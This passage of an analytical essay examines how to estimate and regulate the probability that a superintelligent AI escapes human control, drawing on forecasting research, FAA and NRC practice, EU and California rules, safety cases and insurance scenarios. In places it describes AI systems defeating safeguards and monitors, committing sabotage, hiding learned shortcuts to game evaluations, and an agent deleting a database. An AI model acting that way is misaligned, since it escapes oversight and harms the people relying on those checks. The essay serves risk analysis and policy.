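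That leaves subjective judgment, in which a forecaster gives a number and asks people to trust it. Narayanan and Kapoor call such estimates guesses. They argue that a good record of predicting elections would not make a forecaster credible on whether aliens will land next year, and that AI extinction is just as unlike anything forecasters have shown they can predict.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that track records can't be used to identify forecasters who exaggerate very small risks. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true risk is one in a million and a forecaster says 1%, the penalty is almost always 0.0001. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never forecasts below 1%. It would take about a trillion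 forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better Brier score, or about 100 million with a logarithmic score.

These totals are so large because the imagined questions cover every probability from 0 to 100%, so luck on the ordinary ones hides the small difference. The difference is easier to detect if all the questions are about rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 1,000 independent events whose true chance is one in a million. If 1% were right, about ten would happen, and the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 23,000. In fact, almost certainly none will happen. Exaggeration can therefore be detected with enough comparable rare events. There are none for AI extinction, so this argument depends on the first one, about reference classes.

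Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect estimates to be too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Under a logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens receives an infinite penalty, which encourages unsure forecasters to give higher estimates. They mention reasons for underestimates too, but set them aside because, they argue, those who want to restrict people's freedom must justify their numbers first.

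### Whether refusing a number helps

Supporters of forecasting reply that everyone who makes a decision about the future relies on a probability, whether or not they state it. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and would prevent a $100 billion loss. A government that rejects it because the risk is unknowable, but otherwise cares only about expected cost, is acting as if the chance of that loss were below 1%, without defending that figure. *Big Bang, Low Bar* similarly argues that when people can't avoid a choice, and doing nothing is one of the options, they have to use rough, disputed probabilities because there is nothing better.

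Describing the risk in words instead of numbers doesn't solve the problem either. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that do good "even if the risk is negligible", but readers could take "negligible" to mean 1% or one in a billion. In September 2026, researchers at Anthropic publicly acknowledged a "non-zero chance" that AI would kill off humanity within ten years, according to *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026). That phrase fits almost every view of AI except complete certainty that it is safe.

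A second reply is that uncertainty doesn't favour inaction. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked how they could call restrictions on AI development unnecessary and likely to *increase* the risk, if nobody can estimate it. The reader also asked why policies need to work if the risk is negligible but not if it is high. The criticism is fair, because claiming that a policy raises a risk means comparing the risk with and without it, which takes some of the same knowledge as estimating the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that a government needs stronger reasons to restrict people than to leave them alone. That is a view about the burden of proof, and someone could accept it while believing that the risk is 10%.

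Forecasts can also be useful when no reference class is obvious. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined estimate that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February, while commentators were still publishing articles that ruled it out. But this is one hand-picked success, and its forecasters had advantages that a forecaster of AI extinction lacks: troops were visibly gathering, other countries had invaded their neighbours before, and the answer arrived within months.

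Numbers may be more useful for making people commit to predictions about earlier events. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and someone who puts it at one in a million probably also disagree about whether AI will soon help hackers black out a national power grid for a day. That question will have an answer, and whoever was wrong can reconsider. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasting AI's abilities and economic effects. They doubt only that people who do well on such questions would also be good at forecasting extinction.

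Another reader of the essay raised a problem that more data would not solve. Astronomers can estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit Earth if nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making them useful. A low estimate may therefore depend on a great deal of safety work being done. If a government cuts that work because the estimate is low, the estimate no longer applies.

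### What experts and forecasters estimate

In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the largest organised attempt to agree on a number. AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to change one another's minds. Narayanan and Kapoor report both groups' estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
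|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The medians differ by a factor of eight, and a quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more. The tournament's organisers found that few participants changed their minds, even though they could win money by persuading others. A follow-up study traced much of the disagreement to broad differences in worldview, which evidence about AI alone would not remove.

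Superforecasters have better general records, which gives some reason to prefer their lower figure. But the organisers could not reward them for being right about 2100, so they rewarded them for predicting what other forecasters would say. This method has worked for questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies. It works less well when everyone lacks evidence, because a forecaster can then do well by staying close to the group. Future tournaments may also produce closer agreement simply because participants have seen the 2022 medians.

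Public estimates in 2026 were at least as far apart. Scribner collected several of them under the label "p(doom)".

| Source | Estimate | Event, where stated |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Around 20% | "Doom" |
| Dario Amodei | 10% to 25% | A catastrophic outcome |
| Geoffrey Hinton, August 2026 | 10% to 20% | "Doom" |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | "Doom" |
| Experts in a survey by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland | 21.5% | Catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities, 2025 to 2030 |

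Yann LeCun gave no percentage but considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some people use "doom" to mean extinction, and others include the collapse of civilisation or humans losing control of society. The individual estimates don't specify a time period, and the survey's "catastrophic harm" could fall far short of extinction. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

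In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the leading mathematician Timothy Gowers writes that in some circles a 30% chance of extinction within five years is not an extreme view. He had only recently begun to study the question seriously and was too uncertain to argue for any position himself. Most of these estimates are neither tiny nor close to one another. An average would summarize the opinions of the people who happened to answer, and would be no better founded than their individual guesses.

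### A rare event or an unfamiliar one

Critics and defenders of these estimates often call the escape of a superintelligence a tail risk, meaning a rare and extremely harmful outcome. The term fits if the chance of escape is one in a million. If the chance is 10% or 90%, escape may be just as harmful, but it isn't rare. Calling it a tail risk therefore assumes that the probability is low, which is the point in dispute.

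If a calculation puts the risk of escape at one in a million, even a small chance that the argument behind it is flawed outweighs the calculated figure. A critic can challenge the figure without finding a flaw, by showing that flaws in such arguments are much more common than one in a million. A developer who announced a risk that small would first have to explain why the argument is more reliable than the safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC).

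At 10%, small flaws and the difficulty of scoring rare events matter much less. Suppose one forecaster says 10% and another says 1%, and 10% is right. About 120 comparable, independent questions would give the better forecaster a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score. It is easy to collect that many questions about rainstorms or elections. Superintelligence has no comparable cases, so nobody can tell whether the forecast of 10% reflects skill or only worry.

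The possibility of a flawed argument also undermines very high estimates. Yampolskiy's 99.99% estimate of doom leaves a 1 in 10,000 chance of a good outcome. If there is a 1% chance that the argument behind it is flawed, and a 50% chance of doom if it is, the chance of a good outcome rises to about 1 in 200. As Ord and colleagues note, doubt about an argument moves extreme estimates, high or low, towards the middle. It doesn't determine how far they should move.

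People on both sides argue badly when they confuse the problem of trusting a very low probability with that of trusting a moderate one. One bad objection is "Pascal's mugging", the complaint that anyone could justify any demand by describing a sufficiently terrible outcome with a minute probability. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that this doesn't apply to AI because the claimed probabilities are far from tiny. They are, but that doesn't show that they are well founded. Supporters of caution make the opposite mistake when they defend a figure of 10% with the formula for model error, which explains why a very low number deserves suspicion but gives no reason to believe a moderate one.

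### One percentage, many levels of harm

Even a trustworthy escape probability would not measure how bad an escape is likely to be. Suppose two systems each have a 10% chance of escaping, and people recover control within a week in 99% of the first system's escapes but only half of the second's, and otherwise never recover it. Both developers would publish the same 10%, although the chance of permanently losing control is 0.1% for the first system and 5% for the second.

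Averages also hide the problem, because rare outcomes can account for most of the harm. In another invented case, an escape does $10 million of damage 90% of the time, $10 billion 9% of the time and $10 trillion 1% of the time. The average is about $101 billion, and the worst 1% of escapes account for 99% of it. If the worst outcome has a 2% chance instead, the average doubles, although the escape probability is unchanged and the typical escape still costs $10 million. The idea of a tail risk does apply to AI here. Escape might be fairly likely and the worst kind rare, or the worst kind might be the normal one, as the most pessimistic researchers believe.

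Reactor analysts deal with this by drawing a curve. WASH-1400 showed how often to expect accidents that kill at least 10 people, at least 100, at least 1,000 and so on. A curve takes more work than a single percentage, but other people can check part of it. Ord and colleagues recommend checking whether a risk estimate correctly predicts smaller, more common disasters, as astronomers do with small asteroids. AI developers could check their estimates against incidents such as the deleted company database and the Hugging Face break-in.

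Even a curve that fits the small incidents would have to be extrapolated to the large ones. Extrapolation works for asteroids because small and large ones follow the same laws of motion. It may not work for AI, because the agent that deleted the database didn't try to stop people from restoring it, as a superintelligence that wanted to stay out of control would.

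## What can a safety decision take from such a calculation?

Aviation and nuclear regulators have used calculated probabilities for decades, including for accidents that have never happened. Both publish numerical targets, but neither bases a decision on a calculated probability alone. An AI regulator could copy some of their practices, but not all.

### One in a billion per flight hour

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) bases the allowed probability of a failure on the harm it would do. Its guidance for makers of large aircraft, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), gives the limits.

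| Severity | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

Engels and colleagues cite 1 in 100,000 per hour as the US limit for aircraft fatalities. On the FAA's scale, that is the limit for failures that might injure people, and the limit for catastrophic failures is 10,000 times lower.

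Nobody could confirm a rate of one failure per billion flight hours by testing. By the rule of three, it would take three billion flight hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. The figure comes from British officials, who started with Concorde in the 1960s. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that 10% came from aircraft systems, so all system failures together should cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million hours. Because checking that total against every hazard was impractical, they assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share, which is one per billion hours.

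The officials reversed the addition of component risks, starting with a total they could accept and dividing it among the components. Since a sum can't understate the chance of at least one failure, that chance stays within the total however the 100 failures are related. It could exceed the total if there are 300 possible failures, or if the estimate for one is badly wrong.

Engineers usually multiply probabilities to show that a failure stays within its share. In one of the FAA's examples, a hidden fault is present 1/1,000 of the time, and a second failure that would then be catastrophic happens once in a million hours, so the two coincide once in a billion hours. This calculation assumes that the failures are independent, so the FAA asks for separate studies of what could cause both: equipment packed into the same part of the aircraft, outside events such as lightning or a burst tyre, and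 shared mistakes in design, manufacturing or maintenance.

For the FAA, a correctly multiplied probability isn't enough to show that a design is safe. It doesn't allow any single failure to be catastrophic, however improbable, and it doesn't accept a calculated 1 in a billion if experience indicates that the failure can happen. It leaves mistakes by crews and maintenance staff out of the calculation because it considers their probability unfeasible to calculate at present. Instead, it asks specialists to judge whether people would notice a warning and have time to act. It also exempts certain evacuation equipment from the probability rules, because evacuations vary too much for anyone to determine the odds, and requires specific design features or reliability demonstrations instead.

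An AI regulator could adopt the single-failure rule without an escape probability. It could require that no single broken monitor, stolen password or mistaken employee be enough to let a system out. The rule would have caught some weaknesses of the kind found in the Hugging Face incident, but it wouldn't stop an AI that could defeat every safeguard, because the AI would cause all the failures.

### Core damage as one input among several

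The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses probability differently. An operator that wants to change a conventional reactor plant can calculate how much the change would add to the core damage frequency, which is how often analysts expect serious damage to the reactor's fuel. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018) explains how the result informs the NRC's decision.

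| Added risk of core damage, per reactor per year | NRC's usual response |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million | Considers the change, normally without asking for the total risk |
| Between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 | Considers it if the total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Doesn't normally consider it |

Each figure is ten times lower for large, early releases of radioactivity. The NRC calls all of them "indicative values only" and deliberately blurs the boundaries. Engels and colleagues cite 1 in 10,000 as a limit, but it is one of these guideline values.

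A small added risk is also only one of five conditions that a change must meet. The change must comply with existing regulations (unless the operator is asking for an exemption) and keep several layers of protection and adequate safety margins, and the operator must monitor its effects. The NRC could have let operators remove any protection that the calculation showed to be unnecessary. It chose a stricter policy because the calculations are uncertain and new safety problems keep appearing, even in a mature industry.

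The layers matter most for what the NRC calls completeness uncertainty, meaning risks that the analysis leaves out. The size of these risks is difficult or impossible to determine. One of the NRC's examples is how well an organisation performs, and OpenAI's decision not to stop its test after a security alert would fall into this category. An extra layer may stop a failure that nobody has listed, even though the calculation can't include that benefit.

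The guide also sets standards that the AI estimates discussed earlier don't always meet. When several parts of a model rely on the same uncertain failure rate, the NRC expects a simulation to draw related values for them, but the bow-tie study drew a separate value for the same barrier each time it appeared. The NRC also compares the arithmetic mean of the results with its guidelines. For Bates's forecasts, that mean was 9.7%, while his headline figure was 1.6%.

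Perhaps the most useful idea for AI is that a change in risk can be easier to judge than the total risk. If a change to a nuclear plant clearly lowers its risk, the NRC doesn't need to know the plant's total risk, and the operator can often make the case without detailed calculation. Similarly, an AI company that adds an independent monitor and changes nothing else has probably made escape less likely, whether the original risk was 0.1% or 50%. The company couldn't use this argument to release a much more capable model, because that would change nearly every component risk at once.

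Nuclear regulators are giving probability calculations a larger role. Under Part 53, a licensing framework for new reactors that the NRC adopted in 2026, applicants propose their own risk measures and targets, and probabilistic analysis becomes central to classifying safety equipment, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The framework keeps layered protection and a dose limit that doesn't depend on probability. For the accidents a plant's design must withstand, the radiation dose at the site boundary may not exceed 25 rem over two hours, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). In July 2026 the NRC proposed a wider rewrite of its licensing rules, citing decades of operating experience, but AI developers have no similar experience with superintelligence to cite.

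### What a limit for AI would require

A limit on escape probability would have to specify an event, a system, its safeguards and a period, which most published estimates don't do. It would also need a reason for the chosen number. The British aviation officials had an accident record to start from. The NRC's safety goals instead accept a nuclear risk of about 0.1% of the other risks people face. For example, if 1 person in 2,000 dies in an accident each year, the accepted risk of dying in a nuclear accident is about 1 in 2 million a year.

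An AI regulator could borrow this figure, but it describes the risk to one person. Each person faces the same risk from an industry that reliably kills one person in every 2 million each year as from a technology with a 1 in 2 million chance each year of killing everyone. Many people would consider the second much worse, because nobody would be left to recover or learn from it. The limit for a permanent loss of control should therefore be lower than the limit for reactors.

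Suppose a government sets the limit on the probability of escape at one in a million, and every estimate it finds defensible is above 1% for the same event and period. Even the lowest estimate is more than 10,000 times the limit, so the system fails whether the risk is 3% or 30%, and experts don't need to resolve that disagreement before the government decides.

A sceptic could object that some informed people put the risk close to zero, so the government has excluded them by calling only the higher estimates defensible. But it doesn't have to exclude them. If it gives a weight of *w* to the 1% estimate and treats the risk as zero otherwise, the overall risk is

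w × 0.01

This meets the limit of one in a million only if *w* is at most 1 in 10,000, so the government would have to be at least 99.99% sure that the 1% estimate is wrong and the sceptics are right. If it were 99.9% sure, the risk would still be ten times the limit. Arguments often turn out to be flawed, so 99.99% confidence about a technology nobody has built seems hard to justify.

The conclusion depends on the limit, however, and some people would reject a limit that ignores the benefits of AI. A government that weighs the benefits against the risk might go ahead whenever the probability of escape multiplied by the loss is less than the expected benefit. If the benefit is worth 2% of the loss, the limit becomes 2%. The government would then go ahead on a forecast of 1% but not on one of 10%, so it needs evidence about which forecaster is right.

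### What developers have to report now

Developers of the most advanced models can sign the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories must estimate the probability and severity of each major risk. They can give the probability in words, such as "unlikely", or as a percentage range, and can describe the severity with a word such as "high".

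The decision to release a model depends more on what the model can do. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists loss of control among the four risks that the EU singles out. For these risks, companies must define measurable tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. Including risk estimates in a tier's definition is optional. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies then compare their estimates with these tiers. They may proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable after allowing a safety margin for problems such as tests that understate a model's abilities and safeguards that someone gets around.

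Companies must also state which foreseeable conditions would invalidate their reasons for going ahead. Regulators would then know when to review the decision, which they couldn't learn from a percentage alone.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the first US state law aimed specifically at the safety of the most advanced AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Large developers must publish a safety framework and send summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to a summary of the bill on CalMatters. The law doesn't require them to calculate a probability. A California State Assembly committee wrote that an earlier version set no particular standards and only required developers to explain whether and how they assess these risks.

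Later amendments narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm, according to another analysis for the California State Assembly. This reduces companies' paperwork, but it leaves out near misses in those categories, which are among the few events that could help check a risk estimate. Under the EU's Code, companies should consider near misses when they identify risks.

Anthropic also described the risk in words in its first report on sabotage by its own models, published in October 2025, calling it very low but not completely negligible. As with "negligible" on its own, readers have to guess what probability that means.

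### What the alternatives produce

Developers can describe the risk in ways other than a single percentage or a vague adjective. Each alternative gives a decision-maker different information and rests on its own assumption.

| Approach | What it produces | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Range or upper bound | The lowest and highest risks that fit the evidence | The list of escape routes is complete |
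| Capability tiers | Whether a model has reached a stated level of ability | Tests bring out the model's full ability |
| Safety case | An argument that a system is safe enough in a stated setting | Reviewers can find any missing or weak step |
| Pathway map | Routes from a hazard to harm, with places to intervene | Analysts have thought of the main routes |
| Scenario model | A probability, and sometimes a loss, for each scenario | Experts can judge steps that nobody has observed |

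Even a wide range can be enough for a decision if it falls entirely on one side of a limit. With a limit of 1%, a system with a risk between 0.01% and 0.3% passes, and one with a risk between 2% and 30% fails. A range from 0.1% to 8% doesn't settle the question, but with only a single estimate of 0.9%, the system would appear to pass. Approval depends on the highest value, which is only as reliable as the list of component risks used to calculate it.

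A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. A developer might claim that its model can't escape from a sealed research network, and divide that claim into three: the model can't break the network's isolation, monitors would notice an attempt, and staff could shut the model down in time. Each needs its own evidence, which can include a measured failure rate. In *The Singapore Consensus*, the first edition of the research agenda discussed earlier, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) add that a safety case must cover the system's whole life and the interactions between its components and the outside world. The monitor that takes 30 minutes to report a change could notice an attempt, as the second claim requires, but report it too late for staff to shut the model down.

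The main weakness of a safety case is that its writers usually want to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review later found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. An AI developer could make the same mistake whether or not its safety case uses percentages. Independent reviewers can at least challenge a written argument one claim at a time.

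Chin's pathway maps deliberately leave out numbers. They show how a hazard, such as a dangerous ability, could lead step by step to an event and then to harm. Chin covers six catastrophic risks, treating sudden and gradual loss of control separately. Such a map can show where a safeguard would interrupt several routes, but deciding whether that safeguard is worth more than one that blocks a single, more likely route requires estimates of how likely the routes are.

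Scenario models try to provide those estimates. Their inputs can come from the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. This can expose misunderstandings, but it can't supply evidence that none of the experts has. Scenario models also have the same problems with independence between steps, missing routes and the choice of average as the calculations by Carlsmith and Bates.

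### Scenarios for underwriters

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, concentrate on the missing routes. They argue that the hardest part of AI risk analysis is that nobody can list the events that need probabilities. An analyst who relies on past disasters will leave out everything that hasn't happened yet. They divide catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have only imagined, and those nobody has imagined. They propose a standing process for moving events out of the last group.

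One team writes detailed scenarios. Insurance underwriters work independently to estimate how likely each scenario is and how much damage it would do, so the writers don't set the odds for their own scenarios. Decision-makers combine the results, and the process starts again.

The precedent is a US government programme that insures against terrorism. It asked insurers to assume that a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium had gone off at a named street corner in Atlanta, in a light wind from the southwest, and to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers. This shows that insurers can price the damage from an event that has never happened. Because the explosion was assumed, the exercise didn't test whether they can also estimate the probability of such an event.

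The simplest version of the mathematics comes from insurance. If *N* catastrophes happen by time *t*, and *Z* is the loss from each, the total loss is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

If catastrophes arrive at a steady average rate λ and don't affect one another's size, the expected total loss over t years is λt times the average loss. With a rate of 0.5% a year and an average loss of $200 billion, both invented, the expected loss is $1 billion a year. There is also about a 95% chance of no loss in ten years, so ten years without a loss would be very weak evidence about whether the underwriters were right.

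This version fits repeated disasters better than a permanent loss of control, which could happen only once. Carpenter and colleagues extend their model to risks that change over time. The problem of pricing the loss is harder to fix, because insurers estimate what their policies would have to pay, and no policy pays out after human extinction.

Detailed scenarios can also mislead. "An AI escapes through a cloud provider during a holiday weekend" can't be more likely than "an AI escapes", but the extra detail can make it feel more likely. Carpenter and colleagues think that rich detail about causes and possible countermeasures helps, and that the process can restrain excessive fear as well as complacency because underwriters have to give implausible stories low probabilities. Underwriters with no record to learn from could still set the probabilities too high or too low. Carpenter and colleagues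 acknowledge that the process doesn't remove the deepest uncertainty, but even a developer that ignores the probabilities gets a longer list of possible failures from it.

### For and against publishing one number

The best argument for publishing a percentage is that it commits a company to a claim others can question. If a company reports a 2% risk of losing control of a system within a year, employees, insurers and regulators can ask where the 2% came from, why the risk is worth accepting, and why a competitor with similar safeguards reports 10%. A company can easily avoid these questions if it describes the risk only with adjectives such as "low". Tegmark's reason for demanding the calculation is similar. The figure doesn't have to be accurate for this purpose, but the company does have to show its working.

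A company that will suffer for reporting a high number has many ways to lower it without lying. It can report about 1.1% a month instead of 12% a year, or choose a narrower event, such as an escape that lasts more than a week. It can also multiply the component probabilities as if they were independent when it should use conditional probabilities.

A company can also lower its reported escape probability by searching less thoroughly for ways its system could escape. Suppose two companies have identical systems, each with ten independent ways to escape and a 1% chance of each. One company finds all ten and reports 9.6%, while the other finds only three and reports 3%. The public would conclude that the second company is about three times safer, although it has only done a worse analysis. Ranking companies by escape probability would reward that analysis and discourage companies from paying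 for a more thorough one.

Tests are open to the same kind of manipulation. Song and colleagues recommend keeping evaluations secure and updating them so that developers can't game them, and ideally keeping developers from knowing exactly which tests an evaluator runs. These measures would help more against deliberate cheating than against a model that has learned to hide its shortcuts, as in Google's accidental training run, where nobody at the company meant to improve the score.

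A low risk estimate can do harm even when everyone is honest. A regulator may approve a system because the reported risk is one in a million, and staff may stop looking for problems calculated to be too rare to matter. The FAA and NRC guard against this by requiring certain protections however low the calculated risk is. They also review the calculations, and the NRC has industry standards for doing them. An AI regulator that wanted comparable percentages would likewise have to specify the event, the period and a minimum list of failure routes, and have outsiders search for other routes.

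The success rate of a single control method is a less ambitious figure than an escape probability, but it may be more useful. Song and colleagues recommend trying to quantify this rate for the most promising methods of controlling AI, and they cite the oversight games of Engels and colleagues as an example. Tegmark co-wrote both documents. A company could publish how often its monitor catches a specified kind of sabotage by a specified model, along with the test conditions and the number of attempts, and an outside team could repeat the test. If the monitor catches 90 of 100 attempts one year and 60 of 100 by a newer model the next, the company has a reason to delay the newer model, even though nobody can turn either result into the probability that a superintelligence escapes.
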